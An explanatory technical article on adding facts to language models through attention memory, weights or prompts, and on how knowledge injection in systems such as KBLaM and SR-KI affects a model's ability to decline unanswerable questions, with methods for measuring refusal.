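# Why adding many facts to a language model can weaken its ability to decline questions, and how to prevent it

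## Ways of adding facts to a model, and what declining means

A language model gets most of its facts from its training text, but users often need it to have others, such as a product catalogue, a staff directory, or prices that changed last week. Adding such facts after the model has finished training is called knowledge injection. Suppose a company injects 40,000 facts, and an employee then asks who manages the warehouse in Porto. Neither the injected facts nor the training text mentions Porto, so the model should answer "I don't know", but it gives a name instead.

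A knowledge base (KB) is a collection of facts, usually written as triples. Each triple gives one fact as a subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, country, France). In *SR-KI*, Yu, Huang and Liu (2025) fitted a KB of 40,000 facts into a model with 7 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They found it harder to get the model to refuse as the KB grew.

Facts can reach a model through its attention memory, its weights, or its prompt, which is the text it reads before it answers. Each route changes something different, so how it can weaken the model's ability to decline questions, and how that can be fixed, also differ. Explaining the attention route requires some arithmetic, which comes first.

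### How attention looks something up

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the attention part of a layer, three matrices turn each token's vector into three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The layer compares a token's query with every available key, and the better a key matches, the more of its corresponding value the layer uses.

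The comparison score is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply matching numbers and add the products), divided by the square root of how many numbers each vector contains. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. In an example with vectors of four numbers, the query (2, 2, 0, 0) stands for "which country is Paris in?" and is compared with three stored entries.

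| Key stands for | Value | Key | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the country of Paris | France | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| the country of Rome | Italy | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| the completion year of the Eiffel Tower | 1889 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The output is the sum of 0.67 times the vector for France, 0.24 times the vector for Italy and 0.09 times the vector for 1889. Real models use vectors with thousands of entries and run many such comparisons in parallel in each layer, but the calculation is the same.

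Softmax weights depend only on the gaps between scores, which matters a good deal for refusal. If the three scores had been −2, −3 and −4, all bad matches, the weights would still have been 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Unless something is added to softmax to prevent it, the model will always read something from a set of facts, however poor the best match is.

However, the facts usually share their softmax with the words of the question. If the example also includes one ordinary word with a score of 1, the three facts together take 80% of the weight when they are good matches and 7% when they are bad ones, and the word takes the rest. So a model can in principle detect that a fact is missing, provided that the scores for irrelevant facts stay low.

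### Facts in the attention memory

A language model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has processed in its attention memory, or KV cache, so that later tokens can attend to them. Entries in the cache don't all have to come from text. *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) adds facts to the cache directly, and most later work that takes this approach builds on its design.

KBLaM converts each triple into one key and one value. A separate, ready-made sentence encoder turns the phrase "the country of Paris" into one vector and "France" into another. Two small trained matrices, the projection adapters, then map these vectors into the model's own key space and value space at each layer. The resulting pair, called a knowledge token, takes up as much room as one token of text, and the words of a question can attend to it as they attend to each other. Knowledge tokens do not attend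 to one another, so the computation grows linearly with the number of facts, whereas for text in a prompt it grows with the square of the length. Microsoft's *Introducing KBLaM* equates 10,000 triples with about 200,000 tokens of text.

Training changes only the key adapter, the value adapter and a second query matrix, which starts as a copy of the model's own and produces the queries used for facts. All other weights stay frozen. The adapters are not meant to memorise facts. Wang and colleagues trained them on invented facts whose objects had no connection with their subjects, so the model could not guess the answer and had to read it from the KB. The adapters learn to translate the encoder's vectors into the model's, and this translation also works for facts that were not in the training data. Changing a fact therefore only requires re-encoding its triple.

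In *AtlasKV*, Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) scaled the same idea to a billion triples, using less than 20 gigabytes of GPU memory. They sort the keys into a three-level hierarchy and search it from the top, so the model doesn't have to compare its query with every key. They too train only the fact-specific query, key and value matrices.

The original model is intact when no knowledge tokens are loaded, and Microsoft presents this as a guarantee. The guarantee covers only that case. Once the tokens are loaded, their values feed into the attention output, and the frozen weights in later layers process inputs that did not occur in their training. The model's behaviour can therefore change even though its weights are frozen, including on questions unrelated to the new facts.

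### Facts in the weights

The older way to add facts is to continue training the model. In full fine-tuning, the model trains on text or question-and-answer pairs that contain the new facts. Every weight can change, so any of the model's existing behavior may change too. Another option is to freeze some layers and train the rest, which limits which weights change but not how those changes affect the model's answers.

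LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune a model while training far fewer weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze an original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 8 (8 columns in B, 8 rows in A), LoRA trains only 65,536. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can keep BA separate so that it can be removed, or merge it into W for speed. Here too, freezing W does not freeze the model's behaviour, because the model now runs on W + BA.

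Direct editing calculates the change to the model's weights instead of using ordinary training. It changes the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes each token's vector separately after attention has mixed information between them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews probing and editing studies that suggest these blocks are a place where models store facts. In one of these studies, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues scrambled the subject of a sentence inside the model, restored one internal state at a time, and checked which restorations brought back the right answer. At the last token of the subject's name, the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers had the largest effect, about four times that of attention.

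The editing method ROME changes only one feed-forward matrix, which it treats as a lookup table from keys to values. It finds the key vector k that the model forms for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and computes a value vector v that would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. It then adds a correction to the matrix so that k produces v, while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. These are not the keys and values used in attention.

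ROME was built to edit single facts, and it fails when many edits accumulate. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, which computes the weight changes for thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J recalled 96.7% of the new facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

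The MEMIT figures count only correct answers to questions that have one, so they would look just as reassuring if the model had started guessing wrongly at questions it used to decline. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that research on editing has mostly checked whether the edit worked, whether it survives rephrasing and whether unrelated facts stay the same, and that later benchmarks found even successful edits can weaken under natural questions and repeated editing. These checks do not include refusal.

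### Facts in the prompt

Placing the facts in the prompt, ahead of the question, changes none of the weights, and the model's behaviour reverts as soon as the text is removed. The prompt can contain the whole knowledge base or, in retrieval-augmented generation, only a few relevant passages found by a search system.

Pasting every fact into the prompt soon becomes impractical. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) puts each fact at about 27 tokens, so the company's 40,000 facts would need over a million. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, the hardware ran out of memory beyond 200 triples as text but held more than 10,000 as knowledge tokens. Retrieval avoids this problem but depends on the search. If the search returns text that is related to the question but doesn't help answer it, the model has to detect that.

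*Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classifies these methods slightly differently, and its use of "adapter" can be confusing. It uses the word for a small added module that stores the new knowledge in its own trained weights while the base model stays frozen. This definition covers LoRA when it is used to teach facts, but not the projection adapters of the attention route, which hold no facts.

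Some methods combine these approaches. *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (2026) describes the usual choice as one between flexibility, which comes from keeping facts outside the model, and integration, which comes from training them into shared weights and risks overwriting existing knowledge. It proposes training the facts into separate modules and switching them on only when the base model seems uncertain. Such a system still counts as adding facts through the weights when we ask what changed, even though the original weights stay the same.

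### What counts as declining

A model makes a knowledge refusal when it declines because the answer is not known or not available, and a safety refusal when it declines because the request is harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes the question template "How can I find the phone number for" a given person. Declining is a knowledge refusal if the person is fictional, since there is no number to find, and a safety refusal if the person is real and the number is private. The replies can read almost identically. Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of refusal separately, though they partly overlap inside the model. Most of the evidence on how knowledge injection affects refusal concerns knowledge refusal, and a result about the Porto warehouse does not by itself show whether the model has become more likely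 to help with something dangerous.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a question the model could have answered. A model may say it lacks a fact that is in its KB, or refuse a harmless request that sounds harmful. Over-refusal matters here because a model that declines every question is useless, even though it never invents facts such as a warehouse manager's name.

A model should decline unanswerable questions, which are most sensibly defined as those whose answers are neither among the supplied facts nor already known to the model. Experiments tend to use a looser definition. Yu and colleagues count a question as unanswerable when the injected KB lacks the relevant fact, and they draw their facts from Wikidata, a public database whose contents a model may well have seen in training. If a model answered such a question correctly from its own memory, the answer would be counted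 as a failure to refuse. Whether it is a failure depends on the deployment. A company that wants every answer traceable to its own records would consider it one, and would train the model to give a fixed reply such as KBLaM's "Sorry, I cannot find relevant information in the KB." A general assistant that claimed not to know the capital of France because nobody had loaded that fact would be over-refusing.

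### Four things called a projection

In this field, "projection" means any multiplication of a vector by a matrix, which models do throughout their computations. At least four different sets of matrices are called projections.

| Meaning | What it does | Some of its names |
|---|---|---|
| Projection adapters | Map an encoded fact into the model's key or value space; a further one makes the queries used for facts | key, value and query adapters |
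| Attention projections | Turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value | q_proj, k_proj, v_proj |
| Feed-forward projections | Widen each token's vector (up), control how much of each entry passes (gate), and shrink it back (down) | up_proj, gate_proj, down_proj |
| Output projection | Scores every word in the vocabulary as the possible next word | W_y, language-model head |

The adapters are present only if facts were injected through attention. The other three belong to the original model. At the output projection, a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model declines when the first words of a refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot", score higher than the first words of an answer. It has no separate refusal switch at this point.

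Papers use these names inconsistently. KBLaM calls the ordinary attention matrices "projection heads", while Huang and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for their adapters. The matrix that ROME edits is called W_proj in the original paper and W_down, the down-projection, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). Hu and colleagues also use the term "output projection", but for a fourth attention matrix that is unrelated to scoring words. Code is more consistent. SemanticDiff's *Method comparison*, which shows a change to a widely used fine-tuning library, lists the feed-forward and attention modules under the names in the table.

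Yu and colleagues suggest, as future work, that "freezing projection layers during full fine-tuning" might restore some of the refusal their system lost. But their paper uses "projection" for both the model's attention matrices and the added adapters, so anyone who wants to try this must first decide which to freeze.

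## How to test whether a model has lost the ability to decline

Measuring the loss requires testing the same model without the new facts and again with them. Models already differ widely in how often they decline, so a single test after injection can't show whether a model lost the ability or never had it. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and a rule for deciding whether a reply counts as declining.
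2. Put the questions to the model before injection.
3. Inject the facts and ask again at several KB sizes, for example 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 40,000 triples.
4. Repeat every run with and without an explicit instruction to decline when the answer is missing.
5. Report refusal recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines) and refusal precision (the share of its refusals that were warranted) separately.

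The answerable questions used both before and after injection should be ones whose answers the model already knows, because it can't answer questions about the new facts until they are added. One can check what it knows by telling it that it must answer. A separate set of questions about the new facts, asked only after injection, shows whether the model can use those facts or wrongly claims that they are missing.

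Each larger knowledge base should contain all of the smaller ones, so that questions about the smallest one have the same answers at every size and only the number of other facts changes. The added facts must not answer any question in the unanswerable set. If the facts are trained into the weights, each size needs its own training run from the same starting model.

The scoring rule can fail because injection may change how a model words its refusals. A model trained to give KBLaM's fixed reply about the KB may stop writing "I'm not aware of", and a list of keywords taken from its old refusals would miss the new ones, so someone should read a sample of replies from both tests.

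The explicit instruction to decline helps show what kind of loss has occurred. If it restores recall, the model can still detect which facts are missing and has only become more likely to answer. If recall stays low, the model may have lost that ability, or it may have stopped following the instruction. Testing each system with and without the instruction also makes comparisons fairer. Wang and colleagues compared KBLaM, which they had trained to decline, with a model that had the facts in its prompt and an instruction to decline if the text lacked the answer. They describe no such instruction for KBLaM, so the instruction could account for part of any difference.

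### A worked example

Wang and colleagues asked 100 questions per run, 20 of them with no relevant triple in the knowledge base. The table shows made-up results for a test of that size.

| | Before injection | After injection |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Answerable questions declined | 4 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Refusal recall | 18/20 = 90% | 9/20 = 45% |
| Refusal precision | 18/22 = 82% | 9/10 = 90% |
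| Correct choices between answering and declining | 94 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

The model's ability to decline has halved, yet its precision has risen, because it now refuses so rarely that nearly every refusal is warranted. Reporting only precision would therefore make the model look improved. The combined figure in the last row also makes the loss look small, because answerable questions outnumber unanswerable ones four to one.

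Precision also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable. Before injection, the same model would decline 18 of those and 49 of the 980 answerable ones (one in 20). Its precision would be 27%, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. The share of answerable questions declined (5% before injection and about 1% after) doesn't depend on the mix, so it is worth reporting too.

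Twenty unanswerable questions are too few to measure recall precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 20 runs from about 26% to 66%, and for 18 out of 20 from about 70% to 97%. These intervals don't overlap, so the drop is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than the table shows. The 90% precision is based on only ten refusals, with an interval of 60% to 98%, so the rise from 82% could easily be chance. With 200 unanswerable questions and the same recall of 45%, the interval would narrow to between 38% and 52%. Wang and colleagues repeated their runs with five random seeds, which gives 100 unanswerable questions in total.

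Because both tests use the same questions, one can also count how many replies changed in each direction. If nine questions went from a refusal to an answer and none went the other way, chance alone would make all nine changes go in the same direction about once in 256 tries.

### Building questions that have no answer

The company from the previous section would learn most by removing facts from its own KB. If the KB keeps the Porto warehouse's address and opening hours but not its manager, a question about the manager will closely match several stored facts, and the model must decline because none of them answers it. Removing everything about the warehouse probably makes the test easier, because no stored key then matches the question as closely. In either case, the model must be unable to supply the removed fact from its training. Private or made-up facts are safest. For other facts, the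 company can press the model for an answer before injecting the KB and drop any question that the model answers correctly.

Another method is to ask about an invented entity, which the model can't have learned about in training. This tests whether the model recognises that a name is unfamiliar. A strange name may be enough to trigger a refusal, however, so a model could pass this test and still make up a manager for a real warehouse. Names made of ordinary words are less obviously invented. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2 for the main ingredients of "Iron Soy Jelly", a food that doesn't exist, and it listed water, sugar, iron powder and soybean powder.

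A question can also contain a false premise, such as "Why is human blood colourless?" The model may have learned all the relevant facts, so the question tests whether it checks the premise before answering. The best reply corrects the premise ("blood is red"), but a scoring rule that accepts only "I don't know" would count this as a failure to decline.

A model may handle one kind of question well and another badly, so evaluators should report recall for each kind. This requires a larger test, because 20 questions split among three kinds would leave only six or seven of each.

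### UnknownBench

Liu and colleagues built a public benchmark, UnknownBench, from invented entities and false premises. Each of its three subsets has an answerable control group.

| Subset | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| NEC (non-existent concepts) | 2,078, such as "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" | 2,072, such as "What is the capital city of France?" |
| FalseQA | 2,365, such as "Name a reason why human blood is colorless?" | 2,365, such as "Name a reason why human blood is red?" |
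| RefuNQ | 2,173, such as "What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft?" | 2,266, such as "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" |

NEC uses the same question templates for invented and real names of animals, foods, countries, medicines, sports and general objects. FalseQA, which comes from earlier work, contains questions that link familiar things by a relation that doesn't hold. RefuNQ replaces one noun in each question from an existing collection of natural questions with an invented word. Only RefuNQ's answerable half has reference answers, so it is the only part that also measures accuracy.

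The control groups show whether refusals depend on missing knowledge. In the 2023 tests, the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights declined 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The chat version, which was trained further to follow instructions, declined 25.5% and 10.1%, respectively. Much of this model's ability to decline therefore came from the later training.

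*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to compare fine-tuning methods. It is also useful in knowledge injection for checking whether the model still declines questions unrelated to the new facts. It has no questions about facts missing from a particular KB, so users have to write those themselves.

### Why refusal rates mislead

In the worked example, the model declined fewer questions of both kinds after injection. It may have become worse at recognising what it doesn't know, or it may have become readier to answer everything. A refusal rate can't distinguish between these explanations. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Refusal Index, which can.

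The Refusal Index measures whether a model is more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. It is the Spearman rank correlation, across questions, between the model's probability of declining and its probability of being wrong if it has to answer. The index is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

A single pass shows only whether the model declined, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. In the first, the model may answer or decline. In the second, they repeat the declined questions and tell the model it must answer. Each question falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model declined it in the first pass and whether its answer was right.

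To estimate a correlation from these four counts, the method assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline it and one for its difficulty, and that the scores follow a joint normal distribution. The model declines when the first score passes a threshold and answers wrongly when the second passes another. The observed refusal and error rates determine the thresholds. The estimated correlation between the scores, ρ, is the value that makes the four counts most likely, and the index is (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

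Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it had to answer them all. If it declined at random, about 25 of the declined questions would be ones it would get wrong, and the index would be 0. The index rises to about 0.52 if that number is 34, about 0.80 if it is 40, and 1 if it is 50, while the refusal rate stays at 50%.

Pan and colleagues tested how stable the Refusal Index is by giving five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. Across the prompts, the standard deviation averaged 39% of the mean for the refusal rate, 22% for the F-score (a common measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the attempted ones), and 9% for the Refusal Index. Asking a model to be more cautious mostly made it decline more often and did little to improve its choice of which questions to decline. Models with similar refusal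 rates can also have very different indices. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B declined 74% and GLM-4.5-Air 71%, but their indices were 0.49 and 0.15.

If recall falls after injection but the index stays the same, the model has probably just become more likely to answer, and a stronger instruction may help. If the index falls too, the model has become worse at choosing what to decline.

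The index can't be computed from unanswerable questions alone, because every answer to them is wrong, so Pan and colleagues mixed them with an equal number of ordinary questions. It also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to give equally stable results, and it covers only refusals due to a lack of knowledge.

One of their results concerns adding facts through the prompt. Five models averaged 0.48 on questions they had to answer from memory, but 0.32 on a mixed set in which half the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer. Irrelevant text seems to make it harder for models to identify the questions they can't answer correctly, though this result is only suggestive because the two sets differ in more than the passages.

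Across all 16 models in the study, the model's family predicted the index better than its size or accuracy did. Accuracy accounted for only about 24% of the variation. The two Claude models scored highest, at 0.52 each. Most of the Qwen models also scored higher than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored lower. Pan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how companies train their models. The evidence for a family effect is limited, though, because every family except Qwen had only one or two members, and two models from the same family could differ widely (0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). The weak link with accuracy matters more for someone choosing a model to add facts to, because a more accurate model won't necessarily be better at declining.

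Newer models still vary widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the percentage it answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part. On the current version of the firm's test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, at certain settings. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is next at 8%. In September, before revising the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with only a modest rise in accuracy.

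## What two large knowledge-injection systems found about refusal

KBLaM and SR-KI both add facts through the attention memory, and both train the model to decline questions that the KB can't answer. Wang and colleagues found that as the KB grew, KBLaM kept declining unanswerable questions but also began to decline questions it should have answered. Yu and colleagues found that SR-KI had more trouble declining unanswerable questions as its KB grew.

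### How KBLaM learns to decline

KBLaM appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It uses Meta's Llama 3 8B and keeps all 8 billion of the model's weights frozen. One of KBLaM's made-up facts is that Samosa Sage is "a philosopher pondering the meaning of life". The sentence encoder, from OpenAI, produces vectors of 1,536 numbers, and the adapters turn each vector into a knowledge token at each of the model's 32 layers.

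Wang and colleagues had GPT invent 45,000 names and write a description, a purpose and a set of objectives for each, which gave about 135,000 triples. They trained on 120,000 of these and kept the rest for testing. Each training example had its own small KB of 10 to 100 triples, because training did not converge well with larger ones. In a tenth of the examples, the question was about something missing from the example's KB, such as "Can you tell me the description of Pesto Paladin?", and the correct reply was KBLaM's fixed refusal. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 400 questions each, so about 800,000 of the questions were unanswerable.

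Because Llama is frozen, the adapters and query matrices have to make the fixed refusal more likely when no token matches the question. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that refusal does depend on the tokens. KBLaM normally adds them at every layer. When the researchers added them at every third layer, the answers were about as good as before, but a smaller share of the refusals were warranted. When they added them at every tenth layer, the model stopped refusing altogether.

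Wang and colleagues suspect that knowledge tokens in the early layers work like an instruction about how to use the KB. In those layers, the tokens for different facts are nearly identical, so they can't supply much factual detail. Anyone who removes knowledge tokens from some layers to save memory should therefore test refusal again, even if the answers still look good.

### KBLaM's refusal results

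In Wang and colleagues' test of 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, refusal recall stayed constant as the KB grew, but precision fell because KBLaM declined more of the answerable questions (over-refusal). In a made-up example, KBLaM declines 18 of the 20 unanswerable questions at every KB size. With a small KB, it also declines 2 of the 80 answerable ones, so its precision is 90%. With a larger KB, it declines 12 of the answerable ones, so precision falls to 60% while recall stays at 90%.

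Placing the facts in the prompt led to the same error, and precision fell faster. This comparison covers only knowledge bases of up to 200 triples, the most the prompt version could hold.

The constant recall is encouraging, but a loss of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. With 100 unanswerable questions per KB size, a measured recall of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. The unanswerable questions were also fairly easy, because they concerned things unrelated to the KB's entries rather than missing details about something the KB describes.

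KBLaM's training data was also narrow. Huang and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different attributes in a dataset by its number of triples. The result was 0.003% for synthetic data of the kind KBLaM uses and 7.9% for data drawn from a knowledge graph. KBLaM learned to decline using three attributes, so its refusal results may not carry over to a knowledge base with hundreds.

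### How SR-KI finds facts in a larger KB

SR-KI appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and at the AAAI-26 conference. It keeps KBLaM's basic design but adds training that directly rewards attention to the correct facts. The base model is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights are also frozen. The facts are in Chinese and come from Wikidata.

Yu and colleagues also wanted each answer to name its source, so they paired every fact with a second entry that gives it an ID, a random capital letter. The model must answer each question with both the fact and its letter. Their test set has 21,253 triples, which become 42,506 entries with the IDs, so their largest KB of 40,000 entries probably holds about 20,000 distinct facts.

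Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers train the adapters with up to 100 entries per example, much as in KBLaM. They then look for the retrieval layer, where supplying the correct fact most improves the answer. To find it, they give the correct entries to one layer at a time and random wrong entries to all the others, and measure accuracy on 100 questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 25th of 28 layers did best, and it still did best with two other sentence encoders. In Llama 3 8B, the retrieval layer was the 30th of 32.

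The second stage uses 1,000 entries per example and adds an attention loss at layer 25 to the training objective. This loss falls as the correct entries gain attention relative to the highest-scoring wrong entries. Unanswerable questions make up 20% of each batch, twice KBLaM's share.

When the trained system answers a question, each layer up to and including the 25th selects the 100 KB entries that receive the most attention in that layer. All later layers reuse layer 25's selection, so each layer reads only 100 entries, however large the KB is. Without this reuse, the share of correct IDs fell from 78% to 50% with 10,000 entries, and from 69% to 36% with 40,000.

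The table compares SR-KI with a version of KBLaM that Yu and colleagues ran on their own task. It shows the share of correct IDs, averaged over three types of answerable question.

| Entries in the KB | KBLaM baseline | SR-KI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.973 | 0.984 |
| 1,000 | 0.782 | 0.947 |
| 2,000 | 0.490 | 0.917 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.868 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.780 |
| 40,000 | out of memory | 0.694 |

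SR-KI's advantage over the baseline appears almost entirely with large KBs. With 100 entries, the baseline's IDs were nearly as accurate, and its wording of the facts was slightly closer to the correct answers. SR-KI did worse when questions used other names for the same subjects and relations, getting 67% of IDs right with 10,000 entries and 52% with 40,000.

When SR-KI had 40,000 entries to choose from, the 100 it selected included 96% of those needed, but only 69% of the IDs were correct. Many errors must therefore have occurred after the right entries had been selected. The accuracy figures don't show whether the model answered wrongly or declined in those cases.

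### SR-KI's refusal results

Yu and colleagues report that supervised attention lowered refusal recall. SR-KI and the KBLaM baseline were about equally good at declining questions when the knowledge base had 1,000 entries, and both had trouble doing so as it grew further.

These results appear only in a small plot, without the underlying numbers, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Each point was probably based on few questions. The steps between the published accuracy scores imply that 450 of the 500 questions at each KB size had answers. If the other 50 were the unanswerable ones, a measured recall of 50% would have a confidence interval of about 37% to 63%.

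The researchers did not report refusal precision, so SR-KI may have over-refused as well. Its ID accuracy puts an upper limit on how often it did, because a declined question can't receive a correct ID. On average across the three question types, SR-KI declined at most about 5% of answerable questions with 1,000 entries, 22% with 10,000, and 31% with 40,000. The true rates could be far lower, since wrong answers also reduce ID accuracy.

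Yu and colleagues also published attention maps for a few sample questions. After supervised training, the model's attention concentrated on the correct entries when a question had an answer and spread across all the entries when it had none. In these examples, the attention pattern could be used to detect that a fact was missing. But the maps cover only about ten entries, so they don't show whether the pattern holds with thousands.

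### Why the two results differ

| | KBLaM | SR-KI |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Facts | English, invented, three attributes | Chinese, from Wikidata, 229 relations in training |
| Required answer | The stored text | The fact and its letter ID |
| Entries per training example | 10 to 100 | Up to 100, then 1,000 |
| Unanswerable share of training | 10% | 20% |
| Attention training | None | At layer 25 |
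| Refusal recall as the KB grows | Constant | Falls |
| Refusal precision as the KB grows | Falls | Not reported |

The share of unanswerable questions in training doesn't explain the difference. SR-KI's share was 20%, twice KBLaM's, and it trained with larger KBs, yet its recall fell. A larger share might still have helped.

Knowledge base size can explain only part of the difference. Wang and colleagues scaled KBLaM to just over 10,000 triples, while SR-KI went up to 40,000 entries, so the test of SR-KI was harder at the top of its range. But the KBLaM baseline in Yu and colleagues' experiments also had trouble declining questions, and it ran out of memory before reaching 40,000 entries, so its ability to decline must have started to weaken at smaller sizes.

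However, that baseline is a poor guide to how KBLaM normally behaves. Wang and colleagues reported little loss of answer quality up to 10,000 triples, whereas the baseline got only 2% of IDs right with 5,000 entries. With 10,000 entries it got 0.9% right, which is below the roughly 4% expected from guessing among the 26 letters. A model that declined every question would also get no IDs right, but Yu and colleagues report that the baseline was failing to decline as well, so it was apparently producing neither proper answers nor proper refusals.

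A missing correction may have caused this breakdown. KBLaM reduces the weight of the stored facts as their number grows, so that they don't draw too much attention away from the question. Yu and colleagues' attention formula has no such correction, and their description of the baseline doesn't mention one. If they left it out, the baseline failed in the way that Wang and colleagues had designed the correction to prevent. The difference in task could also have contributed, because SR-KI's questions require exact names and letters. KBLaM compresses each fact into a single vector, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may lose exact names and numbers.

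Yu and colleagues' retrieval scores for the baseline also need careful interpretation, because they measured them at layer 25, which they had chosen for SR-KI. With 100 entries, only 47% of the needed entries were among the baseline's top ten at that layer, even though 97% of its IDs were correct. The baseline must have found many of its facts at other layers. In the original KBLaM, attention clearly picked out the correct fact at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B.

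The source of the facts could also affect refusal. Recall might have fallen as the KB grew because a larger sample of Wikidata contains more people with similar names and more facts of the same kind, and so more near matches for a question whose answer is missing. KBLaM's invented names, such as Pixelated Prose and Matrix Monument, are easier to tell apart. Qwen could also answer some questions correctly from its own memory, which counts as a failure to decline. That could lower recall at every KB size, but it doesn't readily explain why recall fell as the KB grew.

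Nobody has separated the effects of the base model and the language, because both changed at once. Yu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to look for a retrieval layer, but they report no refusal results for that model. Running both systems on the same model and facts, with KBLaM's correction in place, would settle much of the disagreement.

For now, the two sets of results are compatible if they describe different systems. SR-KI's recall falls with attention training, while KBLaM's may hold steady without it. The only direct evidence against this reading is the baseline, which had stopped working properly at the sizes that matter most.

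### Is SR-KI's loss minor?

In the conference version, Yu and colleagues write that the "minor decline in refusal ability is outweighed" by SR-KI's advantages with large KBs, but they also list limited refusal ability among the system's limitations. Both statements can be true, because the decline is relative to the baseline, while the limitation is about how poorly SR-KI refuses overall. If both systems refuse poorly with a large KB, SR-KI can be only slightly worse than the baseline and still have a serious problem.

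Yu and colleagues' evidence supports calling the gap minor only up to about 1,000 entries, where the baseline still works. Beyond 5,000, the baseline's answers are unusable, and at 40,000 there is no baseline. The decline in SR-KI's own recall as its knowledge base grows matters more than the gap to someone who wants to use the system, and Yu and colleagues describe it as struggling there.

Whether better answers outweigh worse refusals also depends on the alternative. SR-KI is more useful than a baseline that gets under 1% of IDs right, but a company choosing a system would compare it with one that works, such as a search system that places a few relevant facts in the prompt. Yu and colleagues compared SR-KI with vector similarity search on 40,000 entries and found that SR-KI ranked 80% of the needed entries at the top, compared with 71% for vector search. They did not test how often a model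 using the search results would decline unanswerable questions, so a buyer can't tell whether SR-KI is worse at declining them than a search system would be.

Inventing an answer can also do more harm than failing to find one. If a staff directory fails to find a manager's name, the employee can look elsewhere, but an invented name may send a delivery to the wrong person. SR-KI's IDs offer little protection against invented answers because they use only 26 letters for thousands of entries, so a wrong answer can carry a letter that looks valid.

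The preprint suggests two ways to improve refusal: freezing projection layers and adding a penalty to the retrieval step. The conference version omits both ideas, and neither version tests them.

### Later systems

Other researchers have since built systems that add facts through attention, but they have mostly measured whether the model uses the facts.

AtlasKV, which scales KBLaM's approach to a billion triples, generates its training questions from triples. Huang and colleagues hide one end of a triple, turn the rest into a phrase such as "the cause of" an event, and put "What is" or "Tell me" in front of it. Every question made this way has an answer, so the procedure doesn't train the adapters to decline. The main results they claim for AtlasKV concern accuracy, performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, and memory use, not refusal.

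In *From Documents to KBLaM*, Zyurikov and Khodorchenko trained KBLaM on facts extracted from real documents, using Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini. On questions about regulations, the average correctness score rose from 0.42 without KBLaM to 0.62 with it. They also scored the answers' completeness and clarity, but not whether the model declined when it should.

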